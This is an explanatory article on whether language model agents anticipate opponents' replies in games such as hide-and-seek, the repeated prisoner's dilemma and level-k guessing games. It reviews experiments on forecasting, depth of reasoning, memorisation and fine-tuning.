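# Whether language model agents anticipate how adversaries will respond to their moves

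## What anticipating an opponent's reply involves

A language model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that chooses actions over time in an environment rather than only answering questions. Companies and researchers use such agents to negotiate, set prices, play adversaries in wargames and advise people who face a rival. In each of these settings, the result depends partly on how another party reacts. For example, a shop that cuts its prices may win customers for a week before the shop across the road cuts its prices too. Whether the cut is a good idea depends on that reaction, so an agent needs some way to predict it before recommending the cut.

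An agent's opponent model is whatever it uses to predict an opponent's replies. The model may be a sentence ("they will match any price below ten dollars"), or it may be only implicit in choices that make sense against one kind of rival but not another. The word "opponent" comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on several parties, and does not imply hostility. Game theorists also speak of a player's "beliefs", meaning the probabilities the player assigns to things it cannot see, such as the other side's next move. Researchers who attribute beliefs to a language model in this sense make no claim about whether it is conscious.

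### From history to payoff

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) divides a round of play into a sequence of steps. The agent first uses the history, meaning everything both sides have done so far, to forecast the opponent's next move. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that forecast. The agent then takes an action, which may not be the best response, and this action and the opponent's actual move together determine the payoff. The result becomes part of the history for the next round.

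The experiments use a version of hide-and-seek in which two players choose simultaneously between two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Suppose an agent playing seeker forecasts a 70% chance that the hider picks option 1. Its best response is to pick option 1 too, with an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

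An agent can fail at any step. Xie and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, recorded matches and asked it what the opponent expected the other player to do. The model failed at the step from history to forecast, as its answers were less accurate than a constant guess of 50% (a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.013). When the researchers supplied the opponent's true expectations, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. This is a small sample from one simple game, but it suggests that the model had more trouble inferring the opponent's expectations than acting on them.

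Other models have had trouble acting on their estimates of an opponent's strategy. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to recover such an estimate from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In about 95% of games, a best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Part of the cause was that the models favoured whichever action was labelled A.

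Those models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which probably hurt their performance. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025), most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, could find the best response once the prompt described how the opponent reasons. The newer GPT-5.4 mini also did better in the experiments of Sobotka and colleagues. It showed little gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but a larger one in games with three.

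Between action and payoff there is also luck. The seeker with the correct 70% forecast still loses three rounds in ten.

### Extrapolation, conditional forecasts and mutual prediction

The simplest way to forecast an opponent's next move is to extrapolate from its past moves. If the hider picked option 1 in seven of the last ten rounds, the agent assigns a 70% probability to option 1 in the next round. Some of the simulated opponents in the hide-and-seek experiments choose at random with a fixed bias, so extrapolation is all an agent needs to forecast their choices.

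Another simulated opponent follows a win-stay, lose-shift rule, repeating its choice after a win and switching after a loss. Suppose it is hiding and has just won with option 1, so it will choose option 1 again. If the seeker also picks option 1, the hider loses and switches to option 2 in the following round. If the seeker picks option 2, the hider wins and stays with option 1. Because the hider's choice in the following round depends on what the seeker does now, the seeker needs a conditional forecast, which is a separate prediction of the opponent's response to each move the seeker is considering.

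An opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift reacts to the last result without predicting what the agent will do next. The more elaborate simulated players in Xie and colleagues are more demanding because they learn the agent's habits and forecast its moves, and some of them treat the agent as a learner that is studying them in return. Against such a seeker, a hiding place that has worked four times in a row becomes risky because the seeker expects the agent to return to it. The agent has to foresee that the opponent is predicting it, which draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions.

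Level-k reasoning describes how deeply players reason about each other's choices. A level-0 player chooses without modeling the opponent, often at random, and a level-k player chooses the best response to an opponent it assumes reasons at level k−1. A higher level is not automatically better, because a player who expects a deep reasoner but meets a shallow one may respond poorly to what the opponent actually does.

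In shallow opponent modelling, an agent extrapolates from its opponent's past behaviour but neither makes conditional forecasts nor foresees that the opponent is predicting it. Such an agent treats the opponent as fixed, or as repeating its past behaviour. This does no harm against a biased coin, but it hurts the agent's performance against an adaptive opponent, whose behaviour changes in response to the agent's own moves.

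### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large that cost can be. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. The agent's payoffs are these, and the rival's mirror them:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the agent earns more by defecting whatever the rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects). The rival is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

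Repetition changes this because it makes credible punishments and rewards possible (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). Suppose the rival plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The discount factor δ is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to the present one. Experimenters usually implement δ as the probability that the game continues after each round, so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average.

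An agent that always cooperates earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects earns 5 once. From then on the rival defects, and the best the agent can do is to defect as well and collect 1 per round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The comparison is the same in every round as long as nobody has defected, so if defecting is a mistake in round one, it is also a mistake in round eight.

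An agent that extrapolates from the rival's cooperation in every round so far expects that cooperation to continue whatever happens. The agent therefore values defection at 5 per round indefinitely, or 5/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Extrapolating agent's estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |

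At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gives up a payoff of 30 because it expects 50, and it ends up with 14. Its forecast fits every past move but is wrong about the opponent's reply. An extrapolating agent defects at every discount factor, because 5/(1 − δ) always exceeds 3/(1 − δ), and the more it cares about the future, the more it overestimates the payoff from defecting.

More data of the same kind would not have corrected the forecast, because a grim-trigger player and a player who always cooperates produce identical histories until somebody defects. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used these same payoffs, with a 70% chance of continuation, to test DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model. Given five descriptions of its rival, the model assigned the correct one, grim trigger, an average probability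 between 0.18 and 0.29, close to what guessing would produce. Its inclination to defect already averaged 0.63 in the first ten rounds and reached 0.93 in the last ten. The first defection is the damaging mistake. Once the rival has turned, defecting is correct, so the high late figure is not a failing in itself.

An agent can't be sure that a cooperative rival would retaliate, but a conditional forecast that makes retaliation slightly more likely than not is enough to keep it cooperating. If the agent assigns probability p to grim trigger and the rest to unconditional cooperation, then at δ = 0.9 defecting is worth 14p + 50(1 − p). This is less than the 30 it would get from continued cooperation once p exceeds about 0.56.

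Retaliation is a harmful or hostile reply to an opponent's earlier move. In this example, the rival retaliates by switching to permanent defection, which cuts the agent's payoff from 3 to 1 per round. With δ at 0.9, the discounted later losses add up to 18, against a one-time gain of 2. Deterrence means preventing a move by making the opponent expect a reply that will leave it worse off. A rival fully prepared to retaliate therefore does not deter an agent that fails to foresee the retaliation. It also does not deter an agent that foresees the retaliation but has a discount factor below 0.5, because that agent gives the later losses less weight than the immediate gain.

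A myopic agent, which weighs only the current round's payoff, also defects, because the payoff is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The extrapolating agent considers the future but predicts it incorrectly. An observer could not tell the two agents apart from the first defection alone, but an accurate description of the rival would change only the extrapolating agent's choice.

The uncertain ending also matters, because a player who knew which round was last could defect in it without being punished. The best plan against a grim-trigger rival would then be to cooperate until the last round and defect in it. If both players reason this way, and each knows the other does, both expect defection in the last round. Cooperating in the round before can't secure later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

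People find even the simple version hard. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had students and online workers play a computer that followed grim trigger, and explained exactly how the strategy worked. The payoffs differed from those above but gave the same threshold of 0.5. Only 1–3% of participants played optimally throughout, and between 40% and 54% at some point tried cooperating again after their own defection had made it pointless. Optimal play is therefore a demanding standard for a language model, since few of these participants met it.

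An agent that knows a game's Nash equilibria still needs to model its particular rival. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. When δ is 0.9, two grim-trigger players form an equilibrium, and so do two players who always defect. An agent that picks "always defect" because it belongs to an equilibrium will get 14 against the grim-trigger rival when it could have got 30. For this reason, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli don't count equilibrium play as proof of strategic thinking. Knowing the equilibria also isn't enough to predict what people will do. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, participants in their seventh repeated game opened with cooperation 49% of the time when an equilibrium could support it, and 14% when none could.

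### Payoffs, rationales and forecasts as evidence

To judge whether an agent anticipates replies, researchers can look at what it earns, what reasons it gives, or what it predicts.

A good payoff shows that the agent's actions suited the opponent it met, but gives little evidence of why they did. Xie and colleagues point out that in hide-and-seek, every forecast on the same side of 50% leads to the same best response, so an agent that gives option 1 a 51% probability plays the same way as one that correctly gives it 95%. When the small DeepSeek model's rival in the prisoner's dilemma moved at random, the model identified the rival in only 26% of cases but assigned 87% probability to the optimal action, because it leaned towards defection when unsure and defection happened to be right.

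The way moves are recorded can also distort payoffs. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their own earlier results and found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, had often reached its output limit before giving an answer. The software logged each empty answer as a defection. Empty answers accounted for 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so most of its apparent defections were missing answers.

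A written rationale may mention the opponent's likely reply even though that reply didn't affect the choice, and a reply can also affect the choice without being mentioned. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates, from a model's intermediate activations, which words it is disposed to produce. In 70.6% of rounds, the technique found words such as "punish" and "retaliate" that never appeared in the written reasoning. But it collects twenty candidate words at every position in a long text, so a single appearance is weak evidence, and such words appeared often even against a rival that never punished anyone. Still, Sobotka and colleagues found a similar mismatch using a different method. In four of five tests, estimates decoded from the activations were more accurate than the ones the models stated. Written reasoning does have some influence, since deleting certain sentences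 from the DeepSeek model's reasoning changed its later predictions. But it is an incomplete record, and it can make an agent look better or worse at modelling its opponent than it is.

Forecasts are the most direct measure of anticipation, provided the researcher asks for the right one. The usual method is a fixed-history test, in which the model reads a recorded match and predicts the next move. Its prediction can't affect what happens next, whereas in live play its actions shape everything it later observes. Accuracy on such a test may also reflect help from the prompt. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict opponents' moves. Its error was 0.012 when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, and more than four times as high when the prompt included only the history.

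The extrapolating agent in the prisoner's dilemma would correctly predict every move in any fixed history of mutual cooperation. To show that it is only extrapolating, a researcher must either ask what the rival will do after the agent cooperates and after it defects, or force a defection and observe what follows, as researchers do with pricing agents. An agent that answers both questions correctly has made a conditional forecast, though it may still fail to act on it.

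## How many steps of mutual reasoning models can carry out

When two sides try to predict each other, an agent's forecast of its opponent has to include the opponent's forecast of the agent, which may in turn include the agent's forecast of the opponent. Level-k reasoning lets researchers count these steps. If a⁽⁰⁾ is the level-0 action, the action at any higher level k is

a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) = the action s that maximises u(s, a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

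where BR stands for best response and u(s, a) is the player's payoff from choosing s when the opponent chooses a.

The usual illustration is a guessing game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, but people rarely go that far. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses in the original 1995 experiment clustered near 37. People typically stop after one or two steps, even with plenty of time and writing materials, according to the literature review in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026).

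### Why many games cannot reveal depth

A researcher can infer a model's depth of reasoning from its action only if each depth leads to a different action in the game. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, call this property level-k distinguishability. A game has it up to depth K if the actions for depths 0 to K, written a⁽⁰⁾, a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᴷ⁾, are all different.

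In many classic games, players who reason to different depths can make the same move. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, every player above level 0 defects, so a player who defects could be reasoning at depth one or depth ten. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of a negotiation in which two players each claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims exceed it. Suppose the pool holds ten items and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three and so claims seven, as the level-0 player did.

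Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed a game called Ring 11–20, in which five players sit in a ring and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. A player scores the number it chose, plus 10 if that number is exactly 3 below its left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above its right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A higher-level player assumes that both neighbours reason one level below it.

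| Depth | Number expected from both neighbours | Best response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

The first three steps each subtract 3. Subtracting 3 again at depth 4 would mean choosing 8, for a total of 18. Choosing 20 gives 20 with no bonus, and choosing 18 gives 21 with the smaller bonus, so the sequence jumps up to 18. It jumps again for the same reason at depths 7 and 10, returning to 20 at depth 10. The game can therefore distinguish depths 0 to 9 from one another, but not depth 10 from depth 0.

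These jumps reveal when a model is merely continuing a pattern. After 20, 17, 14 and 11, such a model would answer 8, which doesn't correspond to any depth of reasoning.

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three known games, in which continuing the pattern does work almost throughout:

- In the modified 11–20 game, each player asks for a number from 50 to 70 and receives it, with a bonus of 24 for asking exactly two less than the opponent and 8 for asking exactly one less. Best responses run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
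- In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins a prize worth 12. Best responses rise from 0 one at a time.
- In Nash Demand, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. Both get what they asked for if the demands fit within 20. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. Best responses fall from 20 to 11 one at a time, and then drop to 9.

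### Accuracy when the prompt describes the opponent

In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar reported tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B on these four games. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct reply required depths from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model got no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions. Each model faced each opponent 20 times per condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a description, followed by the percentage with past actions only.

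| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash Demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description, three of the four models answered correctly in most trials, including trials that required many more steps than people usually take. The Ring results matter most because a model can't find the right answers by subtracting a constant. Qwen and DeepSeek did about as well in Ring as in the other games, but Gemma did worse and tended to fail at depths 9 and 10.

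Sonnet 4.6 scored between 41% and 54%, but it came within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. Beyond depth 4, it consistently stopped one step short. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the sequence of numbers from each model's written reasoning, and then checked every step. Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but it miscounted the levels and ended its chains too early.

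An agent that misjudges how many steps its opponent reasons can do worse than one that ignores the opponent. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent asks for 60, and the best reply is 58, worth 82 with the bonus. An agent that counts one level too few expects 62, so it asks for 60 and receives 60 with no bonus. It would have earned more by ignoring the opponent and asking for 70.

The prompt's wording may have caused the miscounting. Up to level 3, the prompt described the opponent in nested sentences (a strategist who assumes that the other player is a basic strategist, and so on). From level 4 on, it gave only the level's number. Sonnet's errors began at that same level, so the new wording, the greater depth or both could have caused them.

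In Zhang and Sarkar's experiments, the models' actions closely matched their stated expectations, whereas the models Sobotka and colleagues tested often failed to act on their estimates. However, Zhang and Sarkar compared actions with expectations only in trials where both indicated a definite depth of reasoning. Trials in which the model was confused were more likely to be excluded, so the agreement is probably overstated.

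### Accuracy from past actions alone

When models were given no description, their accuracy stayed high in the modified 11–20 game and fell almost to zero in Nash Demand. But neither result is much evidence of how many steps models can reason through. If nearly all of an opponent's past actions are the same number, a model can expect that number again and respond to it once. Replying correctly to a level-8 opponent then takes no more reasoning than replying correctly to a level-1 opponent. This may also be why Sonnet did better without a description in two of the games, since it no longer had to count levels.

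The scoring method partly explains the low scores. Zhang and Sarkar simulated opponents who usually choose the action their level prescribes but sometimes choose another, more often one with a nearly equal payoff. The table uses the least noisy of three settings. An answer counts as correct if it is the best response to the prescribed action, but the best response to the opponent's actual mixture of actions can be quite different.

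The paper's sampling formula implies that a level-1 opponent in Nash Demand asks for 19 about 41% of the time, 18 about 24% of the time and 17 about 14% of the time. The "correct" reply of 18 rarely earns anything unless the opponent asks for 19, so its expected payoff is about 5.9, compared with about 10.5 for a demand of 15. An agent that read the history perfectly and maximised its expected payoff would therefore have received no credit.

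The same problem affects other games. In the all-pay auction, the most profitable bid against a level-1 opponent is 3, but the answer scored as correct is 2. This is consistent with the errors there, since 78–90% of answers fell within one level of the target but only 10–18% matched it. In the modified 11–20 game, the models answered 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials against the deepest opponent. Zhang and Sarkar interpret this as falling back to level 0. But against that opponent, which is noisy, asking for 70 earns 70, while asking for 50 earns about 68 on average. The models often departed from the level-k sequence, but their scores are weak evidence that they misread their opponents.

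Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether each model wrote that its opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice, as in "the opponent expects me to choose X". Every model was more accurate in the trials where it did.

| Model | Accuracy without such a statement | Accuracy with one | Share of trials with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
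| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |

The statements may not have caused the improvement, since a clear history could make a model both more likely to reason this way and more likely to answer correctly. Zhang and Sarkar also write that the better-performing models made these statements more often, but in their figures Sonnet made them least often and had the highest overall accuracy, at about 21%, compared with 17–18% for the other three.

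### How deeply models reason when nobody sets the depth

A model that can carry out ten steps may not do so unprompted. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested both the ability and its unprompted use in 2025, using the beauty contest, the original 11–20 game and a table of payoffs with no story. Most models found the best response to a described opponent even when this took many steps of reasoning, and errors in the beauty contest came mostly from arithmetic with decimals.

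In the beauty contest, most models stopped after three or four steps when the prompt didn't specify a depth. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 most often stopped at level 3. In 37% of Claude's runs and 21% of o3's, the written reasoning continued past the number the model finally chose. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli suggest that the models were responding to expectations about human behaviour learned from their training data.

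The models' answers also depended on who the opponent was. o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 with reasoning typically played at level 2 against humans. Against experts, they played the equilibrium. Against another language model, Claude played at level 4 and DeepSeek at level 3, while o3 again played the equilibrium. This is a simple form of opponent modelling, based on how the opponent was labelled instead of how it behaved.

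In the original 11–20 game, models switched from step-by-step reasoning to other methods. Each player asks for a number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. The best response to any number is one less, except that the best response to 11 is 20, so further reasoning goes in a circle and never settles on an answer. In equilibrium, players randomise over the numbers from 15 to 20. Some models referred to this equilibrium in their reasoning, and others used simple rules, such as choosing the end of a range. Both groups kept choosing the same one or few numbers, even when the researchers increased the randomness of their output. This makes them easy to exploit. For example, an opponent who knows that a model always asks for 19 can ask for 18 and receive 38.

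A model's depth of reasoning in one game is a poor guide to its depth in another. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 22 models play 13 games 30 times each. They used the models' choices to estimate τ, the average depth of reasoning, and γ, which measures how reliably a player picks the option it expects to have the higher payoff. A level-k player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(γkU), where U is the action's expected payoff. Estimating γ separately helps avoid mistaking careless choices for shallow reasoning.

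OpenAI's o1 had an estimated reasoning depth of 4.7 in the basic competitive game and 0.1 in the basic game of mixed motives. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.1 in the same competitive game and 3.6 in the basic cooperation game. Longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better choices.

But some of this variation may have little to do with depth of reasoning. The basic mixed-motive game is a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which players at every level above 0 defect. A model that cooperates therefore gets a low estimate of τ, whether it did not reason about the other player or gave some weight to the joint outcome.

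Missing answers can also distort measurements of depth. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found in their audit that software had filled in the equilibrium bid for 88.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's entries in an auction, which made a model that had mostly failed to answer appear to play perfectly. Zhang and Sarkar avoided this problem by marking completed trials without an answer as incorrect.

### Whether models are recalling famous games

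The beauty contest and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks, so a model could give the right answer from memory. One test is to change a familiar game and see whether the model's play changes with it. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using Claude models from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, along with DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

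Renaming the actions had little effect on the stronger models, though it made Mistral Large less consistent. Changing the payoffs caused more trouble. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes whenever rock met paper, which shifts the equilibrium from one third for each action to 60% scissors and 20% each for rock and paper. Many models stayed close to one third each, so an opponent who always played paper would gain an average of about two thirds of a point per round against them. The stronger models adapted better, so memory explains only part of the results.

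Another approach is to generate games that no textbook contains. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) filled payoff tables with random numbers to make games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They then asked Qwen3.5-9B for both players' equilibrium strategies, giving it four attempts at each game. An answer counted as a success if the players could gain only a little by switching to their best responses.

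The model answered the textbook games perfectly, but succeeded on only 34% of random payoff tables with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Always picking the action with the best worst-case payoff succeeded on 72% of the two-action tables. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success on the two-action tables from 34% to 10%. After training on solved two- and three-action games, it succeeded on 61% of the five-action games, which it had not been trained on.

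This is good evidence of memorisation in one small model, but it is hard to generalise to others. Nie and colleagues required answers in a strict format, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced valid answers only 8% of the time. They also say their findings are not a general law of strategic reasoning. Computing an equilibrium also differs from working out the reply to an opponent whose depth of reasoning is known.

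Newer models do well on games they can't have memorised. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents two-player betting games with new rules, and they solved 27 of these games exactly. Five frontier models broke even against perfect play. GPT-6 Astra, added to the tests in September 2026, chose an action at least as good as any alternative in 99.1% of its decisions. These models may still draw on general knowledge of poker and similar games.

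### Why deeper is not always better

An agent does best when it reasons one level deeper than its opponent. In Ring 11–20, a level-2 player chooses 14, so the best reply is 11, which scores 21. An agent that reasons to depth 9 chooses 13, earns neither bonus and scores 13.

Models have often overestimated their opponents in the beauty contest. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 the same groups of opponents that people had faced in earlier experiments. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly chose lower numbers than the people had, which suggests that they expected more sophisticated opponents. Teo puts the models' typical guess at around 18. If the average guess in a large group is 37, the target is about 25, so a guess of 18 is too low and the equilibrium guess of 0 is much worse.

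With only two players, how deeply a player reasons about the opponent doesn't matter, because the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average and 0 can never lose. None of the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested chose 0 consistently. They treated the game as if it required predicting the opponent.

A depth of reasoning that suits the first round of a game may also stop suiting later rounds. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play ten rounds of a game in which four players contribute to a shared fund. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, and people usually contribute less as the rounds pass. The models' contributions held steady or rose, and didn't fall in the last round even when Teo pointed it out in the prompt. Teo concludes that these models settle on a depth of reasoning for a type of game and don't revise it during play. The models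 are small and old by current standards, so stronger ones may behave differently.

Recent models appear to be limited more by not knowing an opponent's strategy than by difficulty calculating a response to it. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs in five of the betting games the researchers had solved, and scored them from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it didn't know the program's strategy and about 1 when the prompt disclosed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to about 1. Disclosure did not help the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.53 both times. When the strategy was hidden, each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn how the opponent played.

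## Whether models work out an opponent from its past moves

In the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues, GPT-5.4 played almost perfectly when the prompt included its opponent's strategy. Real opponents rarely reveal their strategy, so an agent has to infer it from their past moves. Xie and colleagues tested this inference separately in hide-and-seek experiments published in October 2026. The opponents were computer programs, so the researchers could look up what an opponent predicted in any round and how likely it was to make each move.

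### The simulated opponents

In each round of hide-and-seek, the seeker tries to make the same choice as the hider, and the hider tries to avoid this, with one point at stake. A match lasts 50 rounds, and a model plays 20 matches in each role against each opponent. It sees the rules and the history, but nobody tells it what kind of opponent it faces.

| Opponent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Biased random | Picks one option more often than the other, whatever happens |
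| Q-learning | Learns from its own payoffs which option has been more rewarding |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss |
| ToM0 | Estimates how often the agent picks each option, and responds to that |
| ToM1 | Assumes that the agent is a ToM0 learner and predicts what it will do |
| ToM2 | Allows for an agent that reasons like ToM0 or ToM1, and estimates which |

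The first three are controls, which an agent can beat by spotting a regularity. "ToM" stands for theory of mind. If the agent is the seeker and has mostly looked in option 1, ToM0 predicts that it will look there again and hides in option 2. ToM1 assumes that the agent is tracking the hider's choices in the same way. If ToM1 has mostly hidden in option 2, it predicts that the agent will look there next, so it hides in option 1.

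### Scoring payoffs, forecasts and beliefs separately

Before each round, the opponent's program computes q, the probability that the opponent will pick option 1, and b, the probability the opponent assigns to the agent picking option 1. Xie and colleagues can therefore ask a model to estimate q or b and compare its answer with the true value. They use the mean squared error, which for forecasts of q is the average of (estimate − q)² over all rounds. A forecast of 70% is exactly right when q is 0.7, even if the opponent then picks option 2.

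The baseline for forecasts and belief reports is a constant guess of 50%. The baseline for payoffs is zero, because a player who flips a coin every round wins half the time against any opponent. A clearly negative payoff therefore means the opponent has found a pattern in the model's play.

### Payoffs in live play

Larger models did not earn steadily more against ToM2, which studied its opponent's play. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the version with 72 billion scored −13.0 and −16.1. A score of −16.1 means losing about two rounds in three. The 72-billion model could still exploit a simple rule. In one of the two roles, it won 49 of 50 rounds in every match against win-stay, lose-shift.

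More reasoning did not consistently help either. gpt-oss 20B scored −1.6 as hider against ToM2 at low reasoning effort, −3.0 at medium and −2.3 at high. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning turned on scored +43.9 as hider against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent but −1.8 against ToM2.

Xie and colleagues also tried a structured answer format, in which the model names the opponent's strategy, predicts its next move and states the best reply before acting. Against ToM2, this raised GPT-5.4's payoff as hider by 9.0 points per match (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). As seeker it gained only 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero. GPT-5.4 played these matches with its built-in reasoning turned off, so the format may have helped by giving it a chance to reason before acting.

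The same format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score against win-stay, lose-shift by 26.8 points per match as seeker and 31.9 as hider. Part of the hider's loss may come from an error in its prompt, which asked for the opponent's "hiding action" when the opponent was seeking. The seeker's prompt did not have this error. A check on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B points to another possible cause. Against ToM2, it named a best reply that fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 as hider. As seeker, it always acted on the reply it had named. The model seems to have chosen replies that avoided its opponent even when its role was to find it.

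### Better play after fine-tuning, without better beliefs

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (trained the finished model further on examples of the task) using 9,600 decisions from recorded matches, each labelled with the action that would have won the round. Before this training, it lost to ToM2 by an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won by 2.3 points as seeker and lost by only 1.2 as hider. These gains are large, but a coin flip would also have scored close to zero, so the model may have learned mainly to stop being predictable. Against GPT-5.4 as a live opponent, the fine-tuned model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

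The researchers tested beliefs on a sister model trained on the structured format, which also played better in both roles. On six recorded matches of ten rounds, its error in estimating the opponent's move fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131 after it, but a constant guess of 50% had an error of only 0.052. Its reports of what the opponent expected were also worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.016 against 0.011. The training examples contained no probabilities, so they did not directly teach the model to estimate them.

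When Xie and colleagues trained the same base model on the probabilities themselves, its forecasting error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. But the prompts in that test described the opponent's type and settings, and most of the gain disappeared without the description. Omitting the description from half of the training examples reduced the error on new matches where the prompt gave only the history. It was 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a version that had always seen the description in training. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0. Even for ToM2, the researchers could not show that the model did better than a constant guess.

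In another run, they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for accurate forecasts and for answers whose parts agreed with each other. After training, its prediction, stated best reply and action were over 99% consistent, but its forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 against 0.078.

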